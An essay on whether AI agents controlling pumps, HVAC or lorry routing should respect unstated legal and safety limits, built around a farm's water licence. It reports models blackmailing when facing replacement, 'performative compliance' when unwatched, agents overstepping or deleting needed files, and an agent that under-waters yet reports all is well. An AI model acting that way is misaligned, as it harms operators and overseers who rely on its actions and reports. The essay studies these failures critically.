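# Should AI agents that run physical systems respect constraints their operators never stated?

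## The problem: a target, working equipment and constraints nobody stated

A physical-world agent is an AI system that chooses actions for pumps, valves, fans, vehicles or similar equipment and monitors their effects through sensors. Its operator, the person or organisation that deploys it, gives it a target such as a soil-moisture level, a room temperature or a delivery time. Farms and buildings have used automatic control for decades, but a thermostat or an irrigation timer does one fixed thing, so its installer could predict the results. An agent has more room to choose, and some ways of reaching its target break an unstated constraint, a limit that applies to the agent's actions but appears nowhere in its instructions. Such a constraint may protect a river, a tenant or a bridge, and the agent's sensor readings may not reveal it.

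### How the agent works

The agent runs a loop. Sensors supply readings, and a policy, the part of the system that makes the choices, turns them into a proposed action. In some systems the policy is a numerical function trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a reward. In newer ones a language model receives the readings as text and writes out its choice. The agent then gives a numerical controller a setpoint, which is a value to hold, such as 21 °C, or a quantity, such as 1.5 cm of water on a field. The controller adjusts the valve or the fan until the measurement matches. The equipment changes the soil or the room, the sensors take new readings, and the loop starts again.

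Speed is one reason for this division of labour. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies on heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC). One language-model system for running chillers took about two seconds per decision. That is fast enough to decide every few minutes which chiller should run, but far too slow for control cycles that last less than a second.

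*Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026) describes a fuller version of the loop, built for a simulated wheat field. Each day six fixed programs summarise 15 measurements of weather, soil, nutrients and crop growth. A language model merges the summaries, and a second one picks from 17 actions: do nothing, or apply one of four doses of water, nitrogen, phosphorus or potassium. A third reviews the dose and can raise or lower it, but cannot cancel the watering. Ordinary software then checks that the command is valid and within set bounds (an execution gate, in this report's terms). After the action, a fourth language model compares the result with the other models' predictions and sends them notes for the next day.

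The system's formal goal is to maximise E[Y] − λE[C], where Y is the yield at maturity, C adds up the water and fertiliser used, and λ sets how heavily that use counts. A large λ favours policies that use less of both, but enough extra yield can always outweigh the extra water. A legal ceiling is normally a hard constraint, meaning that no gain in yield can justify exceeding it, and the formula contains no such constraint. The irrigation total to date is one of the 15 measurements, so the agent had the figure that a water licence would cap but no limit to compare it with.

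### How far such agents have come

The wheat season lasted 241 days and was entirely simulated, with no real pumps running. Kaushik and colleagues also trained a reinforcement-learning policy on the same simulator. Under the conditions it was trained on, that policy produced 5,976 kg per hectare. The language-model agent, which had no training for the task, produced 4,152 kg, or about 69% as much. When the researchers changed the place, the soil and the weather year, the agent's yield rose to 6,519 kg and the trained policy's fell to 110 kg. That gap probably reflects the policy's training on a single environment as much as any strength of the agent. The agent also used far less irrigation water, 21 cm and 28.5 cm in the two settings, compared with 141 cm and 113 cm for the trained policy.

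Evidence from real buildings is thin too. Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and classed 63 as research only, three as near-term and none as ready for industry to adopt now. Fifteen of the studies concern control, and 12 of those were done entirely in simulation. A project on a hospital's chillers, which its own researchers describe as a field study, used a simulation calibrated to the plant. Nearly all the real-building evidence on control comes from one programme, Office-in-the-Loop. Its model received sensor data, overhead heat maps of a working office and comments from the people in it, and issued setpoints. The programme ran for about seven and a half weeks over two periods, with people in the loop throughout, and reported energy savings of 47.9%. The review covers only peer-reviewed work indexed by the end of March 2026, so it will lag behind what companies and amateurs are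 trying.

Amateurs have been less cautious. A developer, Martin DeVido, put Anthropic's model Claude in charge of a tomato plant called Sol. According to dri.es' *Claude is growing a tomato plant*, Claude checks temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide and soil moisture about every 30 minutes and decides whether to switch on the grow light, heat mat, fan or pump. Anthropic's notice for DeVido's talk, *Claude and Sol the trophy tomato* (2026), reports 100 days without human intervention, a crash on day 30, and a separate "guardian" program that handles recovery. In August 2026 a hobbyist who posts as TheMarkPenney described a local AI that reads soil sensors and the weather and waters two garden zones through a smart valve, skipping beds that are already damp. Overwatering a tomato harms nobody else, but when the same kind of system controls a farm's river pump or a care home's hot water, other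 people depend on it staying within certain limits.

### Environmental, safety and legal limits

Irrigation is the environmental example. In England, anyone who takes more than 20 cubic metres of water a day from a river, lake or aquifer generally needs an abstraction licence (Environment Agency, 2026). The licences protect the environment and the rights of other lawful users. Many have a "hands-off flow" condition, which requires the holder to take less water or stop when the river runs low. In a drought, the agency can also restrict spray irrigation across a catchment under Section 57 of the Water Resources Act 1991. The annual quantity in a licence is an upper limit. One licence that the agency issued to a water company includes the sentence "You must not abstract more than the quantity specified in the licence."

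A building's hot water system has safety constraints that an operator may not state. Legionella, the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, grows in lukewarm water and is controlled mainly by temperature. *Hot and cold water systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), recommends storing hot water at 60 °C or more and having it reach 50 °C at the taps within a minute, or 55 °C in healthcare premises. An agent with a target of cutting the heating bill can save energy immediately by letting the tank drift down to 50 °C. The taps still run warm, and an ordinary temperature sensor doesn't detect bacteria. Hotter water brings a different risk, because above 44 °C at the tap it can scald. Where vulnerable people use a bath or shower and that risk is significant, the building must have mixing valves that keep the water at or below 44 °C.

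Drivers' hours are the legal example. Under the *Assimilated rules*, the former EU rules that the UK still applies to most goods vehicles over 3.5 tonnes, a driver may drive up to nine hours a day, or ten hours twice a week, and no more than 56 hours in a week. The driver must also take a break of at least 45 minutes after at most four and a half hours of driving. For a planning agent that has to speed up deliveries, cutting that break would be an effective way to do it, because every later drop would happen 45 minutes earlier.

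These labels describe what a limit is for, and a limit can have more than one. The licence is both a legal limit and an environmental one. Fresh air at work protects health, and it is also a legal duty, because regulation 6 of *The Workplace (Health, Safety and Welfare) Regulations 1992* requires enough fresh or purified air in every enclosed workplace. HSE's *Assessing the risk of poor ventilation* puts the normal minimum at 5 to 8 litres per second for each occupant, and some building guides recommend 10. For an office of 40 people, the minimum is 200 to 320 litres per second, and in January the heating has to warm all of that air. An agent that shuts the dampers can hold the office at 21 °C for less money, but the air goes stale.

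The purpose of a limit still matters, because it often determines who can waive it. The A1088 in Suffolk has two weight limits. One is environmental, and lorries with an exemption permit may ignore it. The other protects a weak bridge, and Suffolk County Council's *Bridge Farm Bridge, A1088 Stowlangtoft* allows no exemptions there for any vehicle over 7.5 tonnes, including emergency vehicles. If a routing agent found a valid permit in the haulier's files and assumed it covered the whole road, it would send a lorry over a bridge that cannot safely carry it.

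### Why the instructions leave them out

Writing down every constraint takes a lot of work. The drivers' hours above are abridged. A complete instruction would add the 90-hour limit for any two weeks, the 11 hours of daily rest, which can be cut to nine three times between weekly rests, and the 45 hours of weekly rest, which can be cut to 24 every other week. Those rules cover only one driver, and the instruction would also need to cover bridges, loads and the opening hours of the customer's yard. Most operators will write "deliver by noon" and rely on the reader to know the rest, as they would with a human dispatcher. Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract.

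A complete list would go out of date anyway. The government guide *Drivers' hours and tachographs* says that from 1 July 2026 the drivers' hours rules extend to light goods vehicles of 2.5 tonnes or more on international journeys, with some exemptions. Limits also loosen. gov.ie's *Minister O'Brien approves temporary derogation of driving hours regulations* announced that drivers carrying certain fuels in Ireland could work up to 11 hours twice a week from 11 April 2026, for an initial eight days. In England that summer, many hands-off flow conditions came into force after the driest July in 190 years. If a farmer had copied only the annual volume into the agent's instructions in spring, that number would have been correct, but the instructions would have lacked the flow condition that applied in August.

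Some constraints are known only to the staff. Buildings are often decades old, and Neubauer and colleagues describe repeated retrofits, missing labels for sensors and equipment, and undocumented changes to control sequences. The building's history is scattered across work orders, commissioning notes and operators' comments, and the expertise to piece it together is hard to retain. A caretaker may know that one wing needs its fans on all night because of something in the basement, but the agent sees only that fans are running in an empty wing.

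Sometimes the operator does not know the constraints either. *Cambridgeshire company fined over £7000 for abstraction crime* describes a firm that officers caught taking water illegally at least six times, either without a licence or while restrictions were in force. Its representative admitted the offences but claimed not to have understood the terms of the licences. The court heard that any farmer should have foreseen restrictions in such dry conditions. If the firm had been running an irrigation agent, its instructions would probably have been no more accurate than its understanding of the licences.

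### The running case: a farm in August

We can compare what an agent might do using one example, with invented numbers but real English rules. The operator of a 50-hectare farm tells an irrigation agent only to "keep soil moisture at the target until harvest". The farm's licence allows 120,000 m³ of water a year. By 10 August the farm has used 112,000 m³, and holding the target until harvest will take another 15,000 m³. The licence is a PDF in a folder the agent can read, but the operator didn't mention it in the instructions.

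| | Volume (m³) | Depth over 50 ha (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed for the year | 120,000 | 24.0 |
| Used by 10 August | 112,000 | 22.4 |
| Left under the licence | 8,000 | 1.6 |
| Needed to hold the target until harvest | 15,000 | 3.0 |
| Year's total if the agent holds the target | 127,000 | 25.4 |
| Excess over the licence | 7,000 | 1.4 |

The volumes are plausible. Kaushik and colleagues' agent used 21 cm and 28.5 cm of water on its simulated wheat in two seasons. On this farm, those depths would come to 105,000 m³ and 142,500 m³, so the first season would fit within the licence and the second would exceed it by 22,500 m³. Limiting the size of each command would not prevent the breach. The largest dose in that simulator, 2 cm, equals 10,000 m³ here, and a command of that size, though normal in June, would take the farm over its limit on 10 August.

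The soil probes don't register when pumping passes 120,000 m³, because the water after that mark wets the ground just as well as the water before it. Judged by the target alone, a season that ends at 127,000 m³ is a complete success. But the extra pumping harms the river, and the operator holds the farm's licence. According to the Environment Agency's *Comply with your water abstraction or impounding licence*, breaking licence conditions can lead to prosecution and fines of up to £20,000, and enforcement usually falls on the licence holder, who must check on anyone allowed to use the licence.

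The figure in the PDF may be out of date, however. A licence holder who gets close to the annual volume can discuss savings with the Environment Agency or apply for a larger volume, which the agency may refuse. Farmers can trade water rights with one another, and the agency's *How we are supporting the farming community* (2025) also mentions short-term options in dry weather for water outside the licence conditions. The operator might have arranged any of these by telephone in July. A drought notice might also have arrived since anyone last updated the folder, in which case even the remaining 8,000 m³ could be unavailable.

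The agent can respond in three broad ways. Deference means carrying out the target as instructed, even if the agent suspects an unstated constraint, so it pumps the full 15,000 m³. Clarification means asking the operator whether the suspected constraint applies before doing what the constraint would forbid, in this case before the year's total passes 120,000 m³. A conservative default means acting as if a plausible constraint applies until someone with authority says it does not, so the agent pumps the 8,000 m³ left under that limit and then stops.

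Stopping can also do harm, since the crop may need the other 7,000 m³ to finish. If the operator bought a neighbour's spare water in July and the paperwork never reached the folder, the field dries out because the agent kept to a limit that no longer applies. Stopping is then over-restriction, but an agent that has only the folder can't tell it apart from obeying the law.

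## Which unstated constraints should bind an agent, and on whose authority

The 120,000 m³ limit in the farm's licence can bind the irrigation agent for two reasons. The operator would probably want the agent to respect it, and the law requires the farm to respect it whatever the operator wants. Both reasons usually lead to the same action, but only the legal reason applies when an operator would rather keep pumping and risk a fine. Other actions are legal and suit the operator but harm somebody else. Each of these cases needs its own argument, because the constraints rest on different authorities and different people can lift them.

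### What the operator would want if asked

An instruction such as "keep soil moisture at the target until harvest" has the same kind of gaps as an incomplete contract, a comparison Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield developed in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). Contracts have gaps because the parties cannot foresee every event, because some terms are not worth the effort of writing down, and because a court could not check others. People who write a target or a reward for an AI system run into the same problems. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow the example of a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward depends only on the boxes. A human worker would walk around the vase even if their contract didn't mention it.

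The worker does so because law, custom and shared expectations add implied terms to human contracts, and these terms bind the parties although nobody wrote them down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that researchers should aim for AI systems that can predict, as the worker does, the terms that the surrounding community would read into an instruction.

English judges have a test for such terms. In *Shirlaw v Southern Foundries* (1939), Lord Justice MacKinnon imagined an officious bystander interrupting the parties to suggest an extra clause. The clause is implied if both would have impatiently answered "Oh, of course!" If a bystander had asked our operator in spring whether the agent should stay within the abstraction licence, the operator would very likely have given that answer.

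Agency law addresses this gap by looking at how the person receiving an instruction should understand it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US law that American courts often follow, gives a human agent authority to do what the agent reasonably understands the principal, the person the agent acts for, to want. If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning governs. Otherwise the agent must read the instruction as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context and any circumstances the agent has notice of. A farm manager with the licence in the office filing cabinet could hardly defend over-pumping by saying that the farmer had mentioned only soil moisture.

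Software is not an agent in this legal sense, so the rule applies only by analogy. An implied term also cannot contradict an express one, and a reasonable agent told to "pump anyway" knows what the principal wants. The argument therefore protects operators from their own omissions, but does not protect the river from an operator who has read the licence and decided to break it.

### What the law requires whatever the operator wants

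AI safety researchers call an agent intent-aligned if it reliably does what its principal (here, the operator) intends. Even a perfectly intent-aligned agent would sometimes break the law, because laws exist partly to stop people from doing what they would otherwise choose to do. If the operator would rather pay a fine than lose a crop, the agent would pump water illegally. It might also delete the pumping records, since the operator would presumably prefer not to be caught.

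O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the fullest answer to this problem in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They call agents that serve their principals without regard to the law "AI henchmen", and they want developers to design agents that refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the principal. They also want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, which it does not do today, and to require developers to build agents that meet those duties. They are mainly concerned with high-stakes settings such as government, and with core parts of constitutional and criminal law. An irrigation pump on a private farm is very different from those cases, but breaking an abstraction licence can lead to prosecution, and most of their reasoning doesn't depend on who the operator is.

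Part of that reasoning rests on how human agents behave. A farm manager ordered to over-pump has personal reasons to refuse, such as fear of prosecution, concern for their reputation in the district and conscience. In a passage quoted by a critic of the proposal, O'Keefe and colleagues argue that agency law developed on the assumption that agents have "an independent obligation to follow the law", which stops principals from profiting by pushing harm onto others. Software that replaces the manager lacks that check unless its designers build in a substitute.

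Designers could instead train agents on moral values, without reference to statutes. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, presents the case for preferring law. Laws passed by elected bodies have a legitimacy that a developer's own principles lack. They come from a small set of recognised sources, they tend to be more precise than moral rules, and courts can settle disputes about what they mean. The abstraction licence has all of these features, while a moral rule such as "Take no more than your fair share of the river" has none. A public agency issued the licence under an Act of Parliament, it sets a numerical limit, and a farmer who thinks the limit is wrong can apply for a different one.

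### Vague, local and unenforced laws

Many physical limits are numbers, such as nine hours of driving or 7.5 tonnes on a weak bridge, but others are vague. British workplace law, for example, requires only "enough" fresh air and leaves the figures to guidance. Earlier writers saw this vagueness as a serious obstacle because they assumed that programmers would have to translate statutes into code. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that current models can read laws as written, look up changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

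There is some evidence that models can also apply the vaguest standard, reasonableness. The workshop proceedings describe a study of how people and language models judge whether somebody was negligent in skipping a precaution. Both gave much more weight to how common the precaution was than to what it cost or how well it worked. That makes the models good predictors of a jury, but if most farms on a river take a little more water than their licences allow, a model that judges by common practice may conclude that this is reasonable.

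Laws also differ from place to place and can change at short notice, as Ireland's eight-day relaxation of drivers' hours shows. This is a bigger problem for a lorry that crosses borders than for a pump that stays in one place. Hernandez Delgado (2025) points out in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that legal regimes can conflict, so that "follow the law" may have no single meaning. According to the workshop proceedings, many evaluations of legal AI apply to only one jurisdiction, so an English farmer can learn little from a good score on American law about how an agent will read an abstraction licence.

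Strict obedience can also cause problems. People tolerate many laws partly because nobody enforces them to the letter, and they resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. The workshop proceedings give the example of European data protection law, where automatic compliance could give rarely enforced rules effects that legislators never intended. They conclude that agents should probably not follow the law "perfectly", at least for many laws. That seems right, but somebody then has to decide how strictly an agent should treat each kind of rule. On the farm, a flow meter that reads 1% high would overstate the year's water use by about 1,200 m³, and an agent that cut off the water as soon as its own meter reached 120,000 m³ could be stricter than any inspector.

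A law can also be unjust. An old licence might give a neighbour ten times as much water for the same area only because the neighbour's grandfather applied first. A law-following agent would still keep to the operator's smaller limit. The usual defence is that the operator can apply for a larger volume, complain or campaign, and that an agent which ignored limits it considered unfair would be substituting its own politics for the legal process. I find this fairly convincing for water volumes, tap temperatures and axle weights, but I would not extend it to every government and every law.

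### The operator's liability and the permit in the drawer

The decision shouldn't be left to the operator just because the operator holds the licence and pays the fine. Over-pumping can be profitable despite the fine, and the fine doesn't put water back in the river in August. The maximum fine of £20,000 comes to £400 a hectare on this farm. If the extra 7,000 m³ added £500 a hectare to the value of the crop, over-pumping would be profitable even if a fine were certain. A fine is far from certain, and courts don't always impose the maximum. The Cambridgeshire firm that officers caught at least six times paid a little over £7,000.

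Lawyers disagree about how well liability would work for AI agents in general. Some participants quoted in the workshop proceedings thought that the rules holding employers liable for their staff could give private companies adequate incentives. Others doubted this because insurers would end up paying, and insurance against cyberattacks doesn't seem to have made companies much more secure. Participants agreed more widely that liability is a weak check on governments, which makes the case for law-following agents stronger in the public sector than on a farm.

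A second weakness is that an agent may use criminal means to carry out an innocent command, and it can then seem unjust to hold the principal fully responsible. This closely fits our running case, in which the operator asked for moist soil and never mentioned breaking a licence. Under English rules, enforcement would still usually fall on the operator, so an agent that respects the cap protects the operator as well as the river.

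The operator may also have a permit that the agent cannot see, such as the rights to a neighbour's spare water. A valid permit changes what the law requires, so an agent that knew about it could legally pump the full 15,000 m³. Because the agent can be wrong about which limit applies, it has a reason to check before acting on the PDF. This possibility is sometimes offered as a reason for agents to disregard the law, but it doesn't justify ignoring a limit that does apply.

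### The letter of the law and its purpose

Hernandez Delgado accepts much of the law-following proposal. Spanish and British law already place duties on bodies that are not legal persons, such as authorised unit trusts, so a duty-bearing AI agent is legally workable. The criticism concerns what "following" means. An agent that follows the letter of a law may look for the nearest action the wording permits. If it follows the purpose instead, it must work out what the law is for, which takes the same contested moral and social judgement the proposal was meant to avoid.

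In England, the farm generally needs a licence only if it takes more than 20 m³ of water a day. An agent that followed only the wording of this rule might run a dozen small pumps at 19 m³ a day each, which would supply the missing 7,000 m³ in about a month. The Water Resources Act 1991 closes this gap by counting linked abstractions together, but no drafter anticipates every loophole. To reject the small pumps without looking up that provision, the agent would have to understand that the licence exists to leave water in the river.

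I think the criticism is sound for vague laws and weaker for numerical ones. Working out that a water licence is meant to protect a river is much easier than deciding what justice requires, and courts have centuries of practice at reading statutes for their purpose while staying close to the text. Under the proposal, designers must still choose whether a law-following agent should be a textualist, who keeps to the words, or a purposivist, who looks to the aim. The workshop proceedings raise this question but do not settle it.

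Hernandez Delgado also doubts that anyone can instil obedience to the law more reliably than other values. The paper cites Anthropic experiments with 16 leading models in simulated companies. When the models faced replacement or a conflict with their goals, every major model committed harmful acts such as blackmail or espionage in at least some runs. Direct prohibitions reduced this behaviour but did not end it. An agent could therefore comply while it believes somebody is watching and stop when supervision weakens. The paper calls this "performative compliance".

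This is a serious problem, but it affects any constraint, including those based on the operator's own wishes. On physical equipment, an execution gate is a partial remedy. This ordinary software between the agent and the pump can add up the cubic metres and close the valve at 120,000, whatever the agent's motives. But somebody has to give the gate that number first, and in the running example nobody did.

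### Harm that no law forbids

Suppose the licence has no hands-off flow condition and the brook is down to a trickle by mid-August. The farm may lawfully pump the last 8,000 m³ of its allowance in one hot week, even though this would kill fish that would survive if the pumping were spread over a month. A routing agent might send forty lorries past a primary school at a quarter to nine, along a street with no weight limit. In both cases the target and the method are legal, and the people or animals affected have no say.

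This group of cases is smaller than it looks. Negligence and nuisance law already covers many harms that no specific rule mentions, and many operators would object to dead fish or frightened parents if they knew about them. That leaves only harms that the law allows and the operator knowingly accepts.

It is unclear who could authorise an agent to refuse in such a case. No legislature has set a limit and the operator has set a different one from the agent's, so the agent would be acting on values that its developer chose. O'Keefe and colleagues object to value alignment for this reason, because AI developers are not a representative sample of society. A developer with a large share of the market would also apply its view of acceptable harm to thousands of farms at once. However, laws lag behind events, as Hernandez Delgado stresses, and an agent that treats everything legal as acceptable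 will exploit every delay.

Some scholars at the Cambridge workshop suggested giving AI systems fiduciary duties, the duties of loyalty that a trustee owes, towards a wide group that might include the general public. The workshop proceedings present this as a possibly richer alternative to law-following. These duties would give the fish and the schoolchildren some standing, but the agent would have to balance their interests against the farmer's crop without instructions on how to do so.

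A more modest rule can settle many cases. When two methods reach the target about equally well, the agent should choose the less harmful one, so it spreads the 8,000 m³ over a month if the crop can tolerate that. Few operators would object. When the less harmful method has a real drawback, the agent should describe the harm and let the operator choose. Refusing outright makes sense only for grave harm, above all to people. Almost everyone agrees about such cases, so the agent is hardly imposing a private opinion.

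### What developers ask of their models

The two best-known AI developers have published documents that take a position on these questions. The documents apply to agents built on language models, but not to numerical policies trained by reinforcement learning, which cannot read them or a licence.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. The October 2025 edition puts OpenAI's fixed rules first, followed by the rules OpenAI can vary, the instructions of the developer who built the product, and those of the user (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's models must consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, including the "plausible implicit goals and preferences" of users, developers and third parties. A neighbour downstream is a third party, so their likely wishes can affect how the model interprets "keep soil moisture at the target".

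The same edition limits what the model may do with this understanding. The model must not pursue goals that its instructions neither state nor logically imply. In OpenAI's example, if a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model may suggest ways to approach the colleague but must never message them on its own initiative. The section "No other objectives", which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date to September 2025, bars the model from seeking revenue for OpenAI, from protecting itself against shutdown and from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality". The section gives whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples of such enforcement. Separate rules govern the scope of the model's autonomy and the side effects of its actions.

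Under another rule, files and search results have no authority by default, and the model must treat any instructions in them as information. The sentence in the licence PDF, "You must not abstract more than the quantity specified", is therefore evidence of a legal limit, not an order to the agent. That limit binds the model through a separate rule, "Comply with applicable laws", which developers and users cannot override. Most of that rule concerns what the model writes, so applying it to a pump takes some extrapolation. If the agent treated instructions in files as orders, anyone who could put a forged drought notice in the folder could shut down the irrigation.

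OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for cases their instructions do not cover, and that this judgement must still serve what people intend and leave them able to oversee the model. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm now includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and a value called care includes considering the people affected and the relevant social and professional norms. These additions are directly relevant to harm that no law forbids.

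In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and in practice, with more emphasis on obeying applicable laws in the description of the top-level rules. In the new text, OpenAI criticises models that follow instructions only literally, because they fail in cases that nobody anticipated, and is equally critical of a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should point out consequences that the user may have overlooked and then let the user decide. An irrigation agent should therefore tell the operator about the cap before it becomes a problem, without assuming that the operator wants a smaller farm.

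Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, dated January 2026, supports a similar conclusion on different grounds. It says Claude should attend to "background desiderata", the unstated standards that a response should meet even if the person might not think of them when asked. For example, a programmer probably doesn't want Claude to switch to another programming language halfway through. Staying within an abstraction licence is a similar expectation, but one that a public authority also requires the operator to meet.

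The constitution compares an operator to a fairly trusted employer. Claude should follow reasonable instructions without demanding reasons, as a new employee would, if a legitimate business purpose is plausible. Operators get less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows, and an employee would not follow orders to break the law or injure people. Anthropic wants Claude to take responsibility for harm it causes itself, but wants Claude's role to heavily restrict stepping in to prevent harm by others. For now, it asks Claude to treat reporting people to outside authorities without permission as essentially ruled out, because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no system for handling reports from an AI.

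### Declining to pump and reporting the farm

These documents rely on a distinction between respecting a rule and enforcing it. When the year's total reaches 120,000 m³, an agent that leaves the valve shut and tells the operator why is respecting the licence. The operator can still open the valve by hand, and is then responsible for that decision. An agent that emails the Environment Agency, or changes the pump's password so that nobody can open the valve, is enforcing the licence against its own operator.

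If the agent is mistaken, enforcing a constraint does more damage than refusing to break it. If the operator did buy the neighbour's water in July, a refusal leads to a telephone call and perhaps the loss of a day's irrigation, while a report starts an investigation of somebody who did nothing wrong. The agency also has its own inspectors, and its decisions can be challenged in ways that an agent's cannot. And operators who expect their agent to report them will keep licences and drought notices out of its folder, so the agent will know less about the limits it is supposed to respect.

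Some people will find this too lenient, since a human employee who saw serious lawbreaking might have a duty to report it. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI left the decision to report with people. The company runs automated monitoring, and after human review it may refer cases to the police that involve an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. A case involving seven thousand cubic metres of river water would almost certainly not meet that threshold.

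Respecting a constraint can also amount to enforcing it. If the pump has no manual control, or the operator is abroad for a fortnight, the agent's refusal is final. If one company's agent runs most of the farms along a river, that company's reading of the licences governs water use along the river. A working manual override solves the first problem but only eases the second. An agent that waters less than the target and reports that all is well also takes the decision away from the operator, who can't correct a choice they don't know about.

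So far the operator has said nothing about the licence. The position changes if the operator has spoken.

| What the operator has told the agent | Would the operator want it to stop at 120,000 m³? | Does the law require it to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the licence | Very probably | Yes, unless the limit has changed |
| "We bought 7,000 m³ from next door" | No | No, if the purchase is valid |
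| "Ignore the licence" | No | Yes, unless the limit has changed |

When the operator says nothing about the licence, the operator's likely wishes and the law both support stopping. If the operator says "Ignore the licence", only the law still does. An agent designed only to serve its operator should then pump, and a law-following agent should refuse. The Restatement supports refusal, since it obliges human agents to follow only lawful instructions. The employee in Anthropic's comparison would also refuse.

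Who can lift a limit depends on what it protects, as with the weak bridge in Suffolk. If the agent had assumed a cap on the farm's electricity bill, the operator could cancel it by saying so, because the money is theirs. The abstraction limit protects the river and other people who use it, so only the Environment Agency can change that limit.

An operator who says "ignore the licence" may still mean only that the PDF is out of date. The agent can say that it will not go past 120,000 m³ under the licence it has, and ask whether a newer one exists. The constraint would go away if the operator replied with the details of the new volume, but not if the reply was "just do it", because the agent already knew that the operator wanted the water.

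## How an agent can infer a constraint, and how often it does

An agent can respect the abstraction licence only if it works out that the licence applies. It can consider what people usually leave out of instructions, read the documents and alarms around it, look up the law for that place and activity, or study how people ran the pump before it took over.

### What the operator takes for granted

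People rarely say what they expect the listener to know already. The philosopher Paul Grice called this the maxim of quantity, under which a cooperative speaker gives as much information as the listener needs and no more. A farmer doesn't remind an experienced manager about the licence or about shutting the gates. The operator's silence is therefore poor evidence that the agent may pump freely, because an operator who thought the limit too obvious to mention would be just as silent.

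The wording of a request can also contain clues. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests AI advice with 400 messages from imagined people in real kinds of hardship, such as a refugee without papers. The messages leave out the restriction the person lives under, but an elaborate workaround for a simple problem can show that the obvious solution is unavailable. Suppose our operator had added "fill the reservoir in March so that we have something to use in August". The agent could infer that taking river water in August is a problem, but not whether the obstacle was a licence or a dry river bed.

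Models are worse at inferring an unstated constraint than at following one they are told. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2026) tested household agents on 290 preferences, such as whether to wash or cut an apple and where to put it. The agents saw a few unlabeled demonstrations, then received an instruction that omitted the preference. When told the preference in words, the strongest models planned one class of tasks with almost no errors. When they had to infer it, their performance dropped sharply, but they recovered much of the loss by putting the inferred preference into words before acting. An irrigation agent could likewise write "this farm probably has an annual limit" before it plans the week's watering, which would also let the operator correct a wrong guess.

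### Documents and alarms in the agent's surroundings

The best evidence on our farm is the PDF in the folder. To use it, the agent must open the folder without being asked, recognise that the document governs the pump, and compare the document's annual volume with the meter reading. None of this is difficult for a current language model, but the agent has to think to look in the folder.

*Implicit intelligence* (2026), the leaderboard for a test built by the data company Labelbox, describes a case in which a user asks a phone agent to delete old interview recordings to free up storage. Four of the six recordings are older than the 90-day retention period, but two of those four belong to unfinished tasks in the Reminders app. Google's Gemini 3 Flash checked Reminders and deleted only the two old recordings that were no longer needed. GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which both rank well above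 it overall, sorted by date and deleted all four.

Alarms, locked setpoints and handwritten labels on valves are also evidence of constraints, because somebody had a reason to put them there. The agent usually can't tell from them what the reason was. A low-water alarm at the river intake may be there to protect the fish or only to keep the pump from running dry.

An agent may also notice a warning and carry on anyway. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five coding-agent set-ups on vague instructions for managing computer systems, in 69 families of tasks based on real incidents. The researchers varied how clear the request was, how clearly it identified its target and how much damage a mistake could do. Cues about possible damage had only a weak effect on whether the agents overstepped. If agents treat pumps as they treat servers, a drought notice in the folder may change their behaviour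 less than its author expects.

### The law for the place and the activity

General legal knowledge can reveal a limit even when the folder is empty. An English farm that pumps this much river water almost certainly has a licence, so an agent that can't find one should assume the document is missing, not that the farm may pump as much as it likes. A planning agent that knows a lorry's weight and which country it is in can work out that rules on drivers' hours probably apply, even if the haulier never mentions them.

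The agent must then get from the rule to a decision by a syllogism: the licence caps the year's volume, the farm has reached the cap, so the pump must stop. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a catalogue of errors by legal agents, describes several ways this reasoning fails. In "premature closure", a model settles on a conclusion before it has read enough and then picks out the material that supports it. In a "syllogism error", the model concludes that the facts meet the legal test when they don't, for example when a statute requires intent and the facts show only negligence.

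Either error could happen on the farm. The agent might read the annual volume on the first page of the licence and miss the hands-off flow condition on the third. Or it might apply the right cap to the wrong total. If the licence's year began in April and 5,000 m³ of the farm's 112,000 m³ were taken in March, the farm would have 13,000 m³ left. An agent that counted from January would stop 5,000 m³ too early.

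### The record of what people did before

Past behaviour can reveal an unwritten constraint. Scobee and Sastry (2019) present an algorithm for finding such constraints in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It uses a model of the environment, a reward that describes what people were trying to achieve, and recordings of what they did. It infers constraints by looking for things that people pursuing that reward would often have done, but never did.

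The method assumes that people usually choose the more rewarding course of action, though not always. If ξ is a course of action, R(ξ) is its total reward and C is a set of hard constraints, then:

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C) if C allows ξ, and P(ξ) = 0 if C forbids it.

Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all the courses of action that C allows, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Forbidding an option removes its term from Z(C), which makes the remaining options more probable. The recorded actions have the same rewards under every constraint, so the best explanation is the constraint that removes the most probability from the alternatives without forbidding anything that people did. The algorithm adds that constraint, recalculates, and looks for the next one. It stops when another constraint would barely improve the match between predicted and recorded behaviour.

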